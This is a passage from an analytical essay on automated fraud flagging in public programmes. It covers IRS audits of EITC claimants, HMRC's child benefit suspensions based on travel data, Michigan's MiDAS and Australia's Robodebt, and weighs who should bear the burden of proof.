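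Much of the gap involved the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a US payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited 1.45% of EITC claimants and 0.31% of other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit. In the main calculation, these two differences together explained only about a fifth of the gap. About 70% arose because the IRS audited Black EITC claimants more often than other claimants, at roughly 3.0% compared with 1.0%. Other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%.

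A claimant can underpay tax by claiming too large a credit or by hiding income. The main IRS programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for excessive credits. To see whether this focus mattered, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 IRS audits of randomly chosen returns. These audits revealed errors that ordinary audits would have missed. They ranked the EITC claimants in this sample by different measures and calculated whom the IRS would have audited under each, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%.

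| How the audits are chosen | Black EITC claimants audited | Other EITC claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective reverses the gap. Excess credits usually come from mistakes about children, and 80% of the returns with the largest excess credits claimed a child who didn't qualify. Such mistakes were more common among Black claimants, possibly because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The largest total underpayments usually came from people with business income who hid so much of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit. These people were disproportionately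 non-Black.

The difference between the second and third rows suggests that prediction errors added to the gap. The IRS uses birth records to help check whether a child qualifies, and those records were more likely to lack the father's name for children claimed by Black taxpayers. Checking the agency's own files, the least burdensome step in the ranking, can't clear someone whose file is incomplete. The agency would do better to ask a school or a doctor next than to treat the missing information as grounds for suspicion.

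In the simulation, 89% of the returns chosen for predicted excess credits did underpay tax, so these results about who gets audited don't show that most of the audits were mistaken. But an audit is still hard on the 11% of filers who didn't underpay. The IRS conducted 94% of its EITC audits by mail and began about two-thirds of them before paying the refund, so a family could wait months for money it was owed.

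Cost helps explain why the IRS questioned these families. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the agency an average of $369.70 in staff time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. The IRS was also short of specialists who audit wealthy people and corporations. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP, 2023) reported that their number had fallen by 40%, to the lowest level since 1953.

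The IRS responded to the research. In September 2023 its commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and some other credits. It also planned to study whether it could check more business deductions by mail, which would make those audits cheaper. Fewer EITC audits mean fewer frozen refunds, but the racial gap among those still audited could remain unless the IRS also changes how it chooses them. Elzayn and colleagues studied returns from no later than 2018, so their data can't show whether the changes worked.

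### When the flagged party is a business

The US health insurance programme Medicaid aims some of its toughest fraud measures at the businesses that bill it. Under the federal regulation 42 CFR 455.23, a state must suspend payments to a doctor, clinic or other provider once it finds a "credible allegation of fraud" and an investigation is pending, unless it has good cause not to. The allegation can come from a hotline complaint or data mining. The state normally has to notify the provider within five days of the suspension. The provider can reply with written evidence, but it gets an administrative review only where state law requires one.

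A business is often a better party to question than a patient. A hospital, for example, has billing records, lawyers and income from other insurers. But a home-care agency with six employees may get nearly all its income from Medicaid and have wages due within days. Even if it contests the allegation well, it might close before it wins.

This happened in New Mexico, where the state suspended payments to 15 mental health and addiction providers in 2013 after an audit. By 2016 the state's attorney general had cleared all of them of fraud, but several had already shut down. Their patients had to find care elsewhere, even though the accused were organisations.

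The federal regulation provides some protection against such results. A state can decline to suspend payments if patients would lose access to care, for instance because the provider is the only one in the area. It can also suspend only part of the payments if the allegation concerns one type of claim. To use these exceptions well, a state would ask how many weeks a provider could operate without the money and who would treat its patients if it closed.

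Suspending money further up the chain can spread the harm more widely. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that after criminal conspirators committed large-scale fraud in Minnesota, the Trump administration froze child care and welfare funding in other states that had no connection to the crimes. State governments can contest a freeze far better than families can, but families still need child care while the states are in court.

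### Bank account checks in the United Kingdom

The UK's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 allows the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to send a bank a notice requiring it to search its accounts for signs that a benefit recipient may be ineligible. The law covers universal credit, pension credit, and employment and support allowance.

According to DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), the department gives the bank a test, such as whether someone who receives universal credit has more than £16,000 across their accounts, the point at which savings normally end entitlement. The bank applies the test to accounts that receive the benefit and to other accounts held by the same person. It sends back the names, dates of birth and account details of those who match, and indicates how they met the test. It must not send transaction details.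 DWP staff then compare the matches with the department's records and decide whether to investigate.

DWP can't give banks a list of claimants, so the search also catches people who receive benefits on someone else's behalf, such as relatives managing a claim or landlords paid directly by the department. DWP says it will destroy such information once it finds it irrelevant.

Banks are a sensible source for account balances, which they know more reliably than anyone else. But a balance doesn't establish whether someone is eligible. Some compensation payments don't count as savings. *Benefits and banks*, Sullivan's August 2026 analysis for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, adds that claimants may hold money in trust for others, and that wages and benefits don't count as savings during the period they are meant to cover. A claimant with £16,900 in the bank, of which £1,500 is this month's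 income, has £15,400 in savings and is below the limit.

The banks carry out the searches and initially pay for them, though they may pass some of the cost on to customers. A wrong match mainly affects the claimant. Banks and claimants have very different ways to object.

| | Bank that receives a notice | Claimant whose account matches |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | DWP discusses the requirements beforehand | DWP makes contact only if it needs to |
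| Time to object | 14 days to seek a review or appeal | Normally one month to seek reconsideration of a benefit decision |
| Appeal against the immediate burden | Can argue before a tribunal that the notice is "unduly onerous" | Can't appeal against a suspension of payments, but can plead hardship or seek judicial review |
| While the dispute continues | Generally doesn't have to comply | Payments can remain suspended |

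A bank that ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse faces a penalty of up to £1,000, then up to £40 a day, which a tribunal can increase. DWP can also penalise a bank for sending inaccurate information, but that penalty doesn't help when the balance is accurate and the department draws the wrong conclusion from it.

The law does include safeguards for claimants. DWP must consider all the relevant information it holds before it suspends a payment or changes an award, and a member of staff must make the final decision on entitlement. But Sullivan points out that the Act doesn't require DWP to make further enquiries. A claimant's evidence about money held in trust may not be in the department's files, so staff could consider everything they have and still make the wrong decision. Requiring staff to contact the claimant before any suspension would let the claimant provide that evidence,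 with little added burden.

The checks had begun on a small scale by late 2026. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer of 2 November, the minister Lilian Greenwood confirmed that DWP had issued its first notice in a trial with a small number of institutions. The department expects the checks eventually to cover nearly everyone who receives the three benefits. It refused to name the institution or the benefits covered by the first notice, arguing that fraudsters could use the information.

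A week later, Lynch's *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (2026) reported that the chancellor, John Healey, had abandoned a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for universal credit. It's unclear whether the abandoned plan was the checks under the 2025 Act, which apply to accounts already receiving benefits, or a separate plan for new applicants. On 11 November, IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) still treated the bank checks as current.

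The government expects the checks to save £1.2 billion over five years, or about £240 million a year, compared with the £9.5 billion that DWP says it overpaid in 2024–25. In another answer published by UK Parliament on 2 November, Greenwood said that the department could not yet divide the savings between fraud, claimants' mistakes and officials' mistakes. The division matters for deciding whom to question, because if an official entered a claimant's savings incorrectly, DWP could find the error in its own records without involving the bank or the claimant.

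### Objections to starting with stronger parties

Stronger parties can slow enforcement. Banks can delay a search by asking for a review, and companies with good lawyers can fight an audit for years. Even without litigation, questioning them can take more work. The averages in the tax study imply that an audit chosen for predicted total underpayment would cost about $345 in staff time and uncover $10,164, while one chosen for predicted excess credits would cost about $34 and uncover $5,952. An agency that could hire more auditors would gain about $4,200 from spending an extra $311. But an agency with a fixed staff would have to give up about ten of the cheaper audits for each expensive one, and could well uncover less money.

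This is a serious cost, and an agency may reasonably keep many of its cheaper audits. But some of the apparent saving comes from shifting work to families, who have to find and explain the documents. The IRS spends the least on an audit when nobody answers its letter. Elzayn and colleagues also warn that avoiding taxpayers who are likely to contest an audit may be unfair and create bad incentives. More people will want a reputation for contesting audits if it keeps auditors away.

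Another objection is that ordinary claimants may not be the ones committing the fraud, so questioning employers or banks about them wastes time too. Gilman argues that organised criminals now commit most benefit fraud, often using stolen identities. She cites an official estimate that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. When criminals use stolen identities, the person named on the claim may be a victim. Sending that person a letter could frighten them without stopping the criminal, while a bank might notice that dozens of claims pay into one account.

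The same argument can favour questioning claimants when they are the ones who broke the rules. Around 25% of EITC payments are estimated to be improper, and many observers blame the complicated eligibility rules. Eligibility can depend on where a child slept for most of the year, which employers can't confirm. An agency can use the ranking to decide whom to ask about a particular suspicion, but it needs random checks like those in the tax study to learn which suspicions are worth pursuing.

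Some people will also object that choosing targets by wealth treats them unequally, but the ranking mostly avoids this because it is based on who has the evidence. Questions about wages would go to the employer whether the claimant was rich or poor. Auditing the largest underpayments would not require the IRS to consider anyone's wealth or race either, because it would count a dollar of hidden income the same as a dollar of excess credit.

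But such audits wouldn't reach only rich people. In the tax study, 93% of the EITC returns chosen under the broader objective would have had substantial business income, which the IRS defines as more than $25,000 in gross receipts. That group includes prosperous people hiding most of their income, but it can also include a taxi driver who spends much of the $25,000 on fuel and repairs. About 10% of the chosen returns would have had no underpayment, almost the same as the 11% under the narrower objective. The IRS should check the records of the company that supplies the driver's fares before demanding a year's receipts from the driver.

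## Stopping payment before or after the check: welfare benefits

An agency that suspects a claimant is ineligible can stop payments while it investigates and restart them if the claimant turns out to be eligible, or it can keep paying until it has an answer. If it stops first, some eligible people go without money they are owed. If it keeps paying, some money goes to ineligible people, and the agency may never recover it.

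The US Supreme Court ruled twice in the 1970s on whether payment may stop before the check, and reached different answers for different benefits. More recently, the UK tax authority tried stopping payment before the check and after it, on the same benefit within a year.

### Two American rulings

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York residents challenged how the city ended their welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility had to discuss it with them first. The city then gave seven days' notice, during which the recipient could ask a senior official for a review and send a written statement. Anyone who wanted to argue in person had to wait for a hearing after the payments stopped. The Supreme Court held that this violated the constitutional right to due process. It required the city to hold the hearing before stopping payments and to let recipients speak, question witnesses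 and get a decision from someone impartial.

The Court's main reason was that people on welfare had nothing else to live on. Someone wrongly cut off would be looking for food and rent money just when they needed to prepare their case. The earlier formula for the cost of a wrong flag assumed that *H*, the loss during the hold, and *a*, the chance that the person contests, were independent. If the Court was right, a larger *H* also lowers *a*.

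The Court accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people while they waited for hearings and would rarely recover the money. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, predicted that agencies would respond by investigating applicants for longer before paying them anything. Eligible applicants would then go without benefits for longer.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits without holding a hearing first. George Eldridge had filled in a questionnaire about his health. After getting reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote to him explaining why it thought his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing, but the agency stopped the payments.

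The Court weighed how much Eldridge could lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce an error, how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and what the hearing would cost the government. It thought a disabled worker usually had less to lose than someone on welfare, because disability benefits didn't depend on financial need and a worker left destitute could apply for welfare. It also considered medical reports more reliable than the evidence in welfare cases, which often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth.

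Both of those judgments are open to doubt. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that after the payments stopped, Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure and had to sleep in one bed. The two sides also disagreed about the error rate. Hearings overturned 58.6% of the decisions that reached them, which was 3.3% of all decisions. Using the lower figure as the error rate means assuming that every decision nobody appealed was correct.

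In both cases, the government warned recipients before stopping payments. New York gave seven days' notice, and Eldridge could respond before his benefits ended. The rulings don't bind British agencies, but in 2025 the UK tax authority gave families less warning than New York gave under the system the Supreme Court struck down.

### The pilot

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families living in the UK. After the first claim, HMRC may not contact a family again until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying for years after the family has emigrated. In *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, investigates HMRC's attempt to find these families from flight records.

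In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline data and sent back the details of 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew the data had gaps. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The pilot also left out ferries and trains, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned.

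HMRC first removed 79 cases, such as claimants who had died or were working abroad for the government. Experienced staff then searched payroll records for signs that the remaining 4,183 claimants still had jobs in the UK. This cleared 527 families before anyone wrote to them. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible, which was 54% of the 4,183 claimants checked.

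The pilot therefore also suspended payments before asking families, including payments to 1,411 eligible families. HMRC was nonetheless pleased, because it had found 61% of the suspended families ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. It took this as support for suspending payments immediately.

### The 2025 rollout

HMRC planned to run the full scheme with staff who had experience of checking tax credit claims. They weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff and decided the payroll check required too much judgement for them. At a workshop, operations, analysis and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process. From August 2025, a family could lose its payments on the basis of the travel data and a few simple exclusions.

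Proving residence also became harder. The pilot's form had 14 questions. In the rollout, anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area got a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC can't say how many people received it but believes that most did. Families had to find return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of their medical records.

HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families by the end of October. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who lost her benefit over a flight she didn't board because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother who flew from Belfast to Italy for a short break and came home through Dublin. The Home Office had no record of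 her return because there are no passport checks on the Irish land border.

The scheme did especially badly in Northern Ireland. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament in a September letter that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90%) were eligible. According to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), a senior official thought that the pilot missed the problem because it probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland. But if 90% of those families had been eligible, a regional breakdown would have shown it. The payroll check may have hidden the problem by clearing many of these families early.

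HMRC told the National Audit Office that its employees opened the enquiries and stopped the payments by hand, following guidance. Their involvement did little to protect families, because the standard process was to suspend payments as soon as an enquiry opened. A temporary worker who hadn't seen the payroll records had little reason to overrule the flag.

The scheme also grew faster than HMRC could learn from it, from a few hundred new enquiries a week to more than 5,000. HMRC realised around mid-October that something was wrong, as calls from claimants increased, yet it opened nearly 10,000 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

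HMRC then ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases and restored payments to 5,327 families by mid-November. HMRC let other families confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the enquiries into families it found eligible, and it backdated their payments. It couldn't tell the auditors how long the average family had waited.

The table shows where the cases stood in April 2026.

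| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible families whose payments HMRC suspended | 1,411 | 14,156 |

The 14,156 eligible families made up 59% of those suspended. The National Audit Office's press release for the investigation, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a lower count of "over 8000". It apparently leaves out the families cleared by payroll records, who had also lost their payments.

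By April, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, it cited this low total and the small number of complaints. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and few people complain even when they have good reason to.

Early press reports gave a much worse picture of the scheme's accuracy. The Detail reported HMRC's count for the end of December, which had more than 17,000 eligible families and only 1,019 ineligible ones. HMRC later found that the count wrongly included cases it had never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Even the corrected December figures were misleading, because HMRC closed most of the eligible cases first. Marks shows that 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible,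 compared with 41% by February.

### Why the rollout found a smaller share ineligible

Moving the payroll check from the start to the end does not by itself explain why the ineligible share fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout, because the National Audit Office counted the families cleared by payroll records in both totals. Without those families, the ineligible share of decided cases is 61% in the pilot and about 51% in the rollout, still a gap of about 10 percentage points.

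Other changes between the pilot and the rollout must account for the difference. The Home Office searched 12 months of travel data for the pilot but five years for the rollout. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer search will find more people who went abroad and came back, and it also increased the risk of flagging claims for children born after the supposed absence.

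HMRC attributes the gap to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone. This probably cleared some families who lived in the UK but would have struggled to prove it on paper, and perhaps some who had emigrated. The simpler payroll check was also more lenient than the original. Both changes could have made the ineligible share look too low. But HMRC ends the claims of people who don't reply, so some of the 9,010 may be eligible families who never answered. By July, after some claimants had asked for reconsideration and most open cases had closed, HMRC counted about 14,400 eligible families and 9,300 ineligible ones.

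One clear effect of dropping the early payroll check was that payments stopped for families whom HMRC could have cleared from its own records. The simpler check later cleared 5,327 of them. The stricter version would have spared about 3,000 families the stoppage if it had cleared the same share as in the pilot.

### What another month of payments would cost

If HMRC had written to every family in the first rollout and kept paying for one more month while it waited for a reply, each ineligible claim would have cost about £117 more, at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child. For 9,010 claims, that comes to £1.1 million.

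This assumes that each family had one child and that HMRC recovered none of the money. Families on child benefit have about 1.7 children on average, and each additional child brings in £17.90 a week, which would raise the total to about £1.5 million. HMRC estimates that the same enquiries saved £60 million gross, so the extra month would have used up between 2% and 3% of the savings.

Suspending payments for that month withheld about £1.7 million from the 14,156 eligible families, again assuming one child each. The families received the money later, whereas an extra payment to someone who has emigrated may never be recovered. The comparison therefore depends on how much the delay harmed the families.

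HMRC skipped this step when it argued from the pilot. Opening an enquiry can prevent years of wrong payments, which HMRC estimates are worth about £6,700 per ineligible claim. Suspending payments at the start of the enquiry, instead of a month later, saves only £117. The pilot's 61% was a good reason to investigate these families but a much weaker reason to stop their payments before investigating.

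The break-even figure is the month's saving divided by the number of eligible families suspended. If suspension harmed those families by more than this on average, it wasn't worth it.

| | Ineligible | Eligible but suspended | Saved by suspending a month earlier | Break-even harm per eligible family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2,245 | 1,411 | £263,000 | £187 |
| First rollout | 9,010 | 14,156 | £1,056,000 | £75 |
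| First rollout with the 5,327 payroll cases removed first | 9,010 | 8,829 | £1,056,000 | £120 |

It's hard to say whether the average harm exceeded £75. Child benefit isn't means-tested, so many families could manage without it for a month or two, which is close to what the Court assumed about disability benefits in *Mathews*. For others, a missed payment could mean an overdraft or late rent. Before the rollout, HMRC predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families. But they would have had to fill in a form whether HMRC stopped payment before or after the check, and the extra harm from stopping it first was the lost income and the resulting worry.

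The break-even figures also leave out what the suspensions cost HMRC. It handled more than 22,500 calls, nearly one for every enquiry, and opened almost no new cases between November and March. It had expected to save £128 million in 2025–26 but fell £68 million short, which the National Audit Office attributes to completing fewer enquiries than planned. Staff shortages also contributed, but if suspending payments before checking caused even 2% of the shortfall, it cost more than the £1.1 million it saved.

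On balance, asking families before stopping payment looks better for child benefit, at least after HMRC has checked its own records. The money at risk is small, and replies from eligible families can reveal a fault in the data before anyone loses a payment.

### Reasons to stop payment first

HMRC had reasons for its original approach, since a debt owed by someone who has emigrated can be very hard to collect. The £1.1 million estimate already assumes that HMRC collects nothing, so this difficulty matters more when an agency keeps paying for longer than a month. HMRC took until January or February to confirm most cases of ineligibility. Four extra months of payments would have cost about £4.2 million, or 7% of the savings, and dishonest claimants would have had a reason to delay their replies. An agency that continues payments therefore needs a firm deadline for evidence.

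Stopping payments also gets people's attention. In an internal report that The Detail obtained, HMRC wrote that suspensions would prompt claimants to get in touch. The pilot partly supports this, since few people took part when HMRC invited them to phone interviews. But a letter warning that payments will stop in a month also gives people a reason to reply. If the letter gets lost, the agency can still suspend payments for a while before ending the claim, and the family will notice the missing money in time to object.

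Interim payments, the money paid until a check is finished, can hurt the people who receive them. In the US food assistance programme, households that ask for a hearing in time can usually keep their benefits until the decision, but they have to repay the money if they lose. A cautious family might fear the debt and give up benefits it is entitled to. One month of child benefit is manageable to repay, but at the $1,000 a month paid by the hypothetical agency in the first section, a year-long dispute would create a debt of $12,000. The agency could agree not to recover interim payments from people who made honest mistakes, but it would then have to bear the cost.

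Paying before checking makes much less sense for large one-off payments. If a criminal uses a stolen identity to claim a tax refund, the agency has nothing left to withhold once it has paid. The same is true of many emergency benefits, which criminals may claim for only a few weeks. A short hold is reasonable if the agency can check quickly. During the hold, it could pay part of the money to people whose identity it has confirmed.

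The Court in *Mathews* raised the broader concern that money spent on people who turn out to be ineligible may leave less for those who qualify. For child benefit the amount is tiny: £1.1 million is less than 0.01% of the £13.3 billion that HMRC paid out in 2024–25. Black's prediction in *Goldberg* is a more serious concern. If HMRC made new parents wait longer for their first payment because it could no longer stop payments quickly, the safeguard would harm eligible families. None of the changes that the National Audit Office lists delays first payments, but this is a risk when an agency gives up the power to suspend them.

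### Results of asking first

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. It now writes to the families who remain after that check and gives them a month to reply. If they don't, it suspends their payments and waits another month before making a decision. The first form has 15 questions, and families no longer need letters from schools or doctors. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who left through the Republic.

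It also expanded the scheme more carefully, starting with 50 new cases a week. A separate team checked how every case was handled, and staff phoned claimants to ask whether they had understood the letters.

The Detail points out that the payroll check still misses people who are self-employed or living on benefits, so they are more likely to have to prove where they live. HMRC has looked at DWP records and self-employed people's tax returns, but by June 2026 it hadn't found another source that reliably improved its judgements about residence.

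Marks reports that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process by 27 July and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. However, the 39% figure includes families cleared by the payroll check, and the new figure does not. Without them, the first rollout's ineligible share is also about half. Under the new process, those families avoid an enquiry, but these figures don't show that HMRC is better at choosing which of the remaining families to investigate.

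The share may also change a great deal, since about 3,450 cases were still open. If eligible families again settle their cases sooner, the final ineligible share will be higher. Marks doesn't say how many families had their payments suspended under the new process, or how many of those were eligible. Those numbers would best show how well asking first protects people.

HMRC now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million it forecast for the five years to 2029–30. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to search a longer period of travel data. It would exclude absences that ended before the family's claim began. The longer search will probably flag more eligible families, but with the payroll check and the month's notice in place, most of them should keep their income, though they will have to deal with a form.

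DWP is considering using the same travel data for its own benefits, some of which people depend on for food and rent. Paying ineligible claimants for another month would cost more for these benefits than for child benefit. But an eligible claimant who lost a month's money could be too short of money to fight the decision, which was the Court's worry in *Goldberg*.

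## Who must prove what, and what silence means

HMRC now warns families before it suspends their child benefit, but a family that never replies can still lose it. Any agency that asks questions needs a default outcome, which is what happens to a flagged case if nobody responds. The party with the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if it is missing.

Suppose an agency suspects that a claimant earned $500 more than she declared three years ago, and nobody still has the payslips. On the same evidence, she keeps her benefit if the agency has the burden of proof and owes the money if she has it. Governments in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands all put the burden on claimants, and all later paid compensation.

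### Michigan: no reply meant fraud

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and what employers reported. Until August 2015 it could take a case from the first discrepancy to the seizure of a tax refund without anyone reading the file. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps in a ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants.

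MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who used the website had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14. The system had no way to judge intent, but if no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

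It then demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices didn't mention that the agency could accept a late appeal if the claimant had a good reason. The agency then seized tax refunds, and after that wages.

The agency's older questionnaire warned people that not responding would lead to a finding of fraud and gave some facts about the accusation. The new one did neither, although a consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised making both clearer. But CSG also wanted the form to offer fewer answers that pointed to an innocent mistake, and it suggested that examiners should need a manager's approval to disagree with the system.

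The cases of two claimants show why people did not reply to the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She had no reason to expect a questionnaire, and she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. The agency found her guilty of fraud and added a $28,380 penalty to an alleged overpayment of $7,095. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and the agency wrote to her old address. The post office returned several letters as undeliverable, but the agency still took $5,984 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk admitted misreporting her earnings but said it was a mistake, though she later signed a settlement admitting fraud.

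The state eventually reviewed the fraud cases that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| How the agency decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
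| Both | 62,784 | About 70% |

The widely reported error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had examined 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The final rate is lower but covers far more people.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but without intending to. MiDAS was therefore often right about the overpayment but wrong to accuse the person of fraud. For someone in Cahoo's position, the difference between a mistake and fraud was $28,380.

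Another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, ended in appeals. The lower error rate in *Mathews* depends on counting unappealed decisions as correct, but Michigan's review found that most of the state's unappealed fraud findings were wrong. In the year to September 2016, judges who heard appeals against the agency reversed or modified 41% of its decisions. That is lower than the error rate the review found in unappealed fraud cases, but the appeals covered every kind of decision, not just fraud.

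### What Michigan paid back

The agency refunded about $20.8 million after the review, and a new law banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies detected by a computer. A class action over the seizures led to a $20 million settlement, but not until January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the state's supreme court had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. Of the 8,205 people eligible, 3,206 filed claims. They received an average of $1,923 for their losses and a further $1,139 each, which was more than the state had taken from them. Extra awards went to 969 people who had suffered hardships such as eviction or bankruptcy. The 4,999 eligible people who did not file got nothing from the fund, even though the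 state's own records should have shown whose refunds and wages it had seized.

The people and firms behind the system paid very little. Gilman reports that two contractors settled for a combined $180,000. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not liable, because the claimants hadn't shown that the procedures broke clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

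Disputes over collection continued after MiDAS. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to keep delaying collection while a claimant appealed a fraud finding (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). During the pandemic, it took repayments from people whose protests and appeals were still open, and a second class action followed. The agency invited those people to claim their money back under a $55 million settlement (*What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement*, 2024), which a judge gave final approval in May 2025 (Ferguson, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*, 2025).

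### Australia: disproving an average

Some of the reversed Michigan cases had a simpler cause. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly over the weeks, including weeks in which the claimant hadn't worked. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did the same with annual wages.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the government calculated welfare debts. The government took a person's yearly earnings from the tax office, divided them across the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits. It invited the person to explain any difference, and raised a debt if they couldn't.

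Suppose someone is unemployed for 13 fortnights of the year and then earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. Her annual earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work. The tax data is accurate, but the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

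According to the overview of findings from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department had matched tax data for years. Before Robodebt, staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient, and asked employers for detailed pay records if the discrepancy remained. Robodebt set out to process 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, mostly online, and left it to recipients to disprove the average.

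Many people couldn't provide the proof. The scheme reached back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some people didn't want a boss to learn that they had been on welfare. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website. As in Michigan, replying could also backfire, because people who confirmed the annual total, which was often correct, weren't warned that the department would then average it.

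Officials had good reason to expect that many people would not reply. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, and many of the letters in the full scheme were bound to go to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. When someone did not reply, the department treated this as permission to use the average, and could add a 10% penalty.

The burden of proof also made it harder for outsiders to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system did. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for ministers. Tribunals had ruled against averaging many times in individual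 cases, but the government continued the scheme. Like Galanter's repeat players, it could accept losing to the few who appealed.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It has since cancelled the debts and refunded the money. A 2021 settlement added about A$112 million in compensation, and the court approved another A$475 million in June 2026 after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence.

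The new settlement is easier on claimants than Robodebt was. Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without evidence. Some people can claim even though a later calculation showed they owed as much as the government had taken, because the government had no lawful proof when it took the money. They can receive A$1,000 if they show the demand caused them a loss, or they can ask for an individual assessment.

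But people still had to register, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms that those who missed the final deadline of 15 May 2026 will receive nothing. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, SBS reports, and whatever is left when the scheme closes goes back to the government. The fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, and the individually assessed ones in 2028.

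### The Netherlands: a small fault and a full repayment

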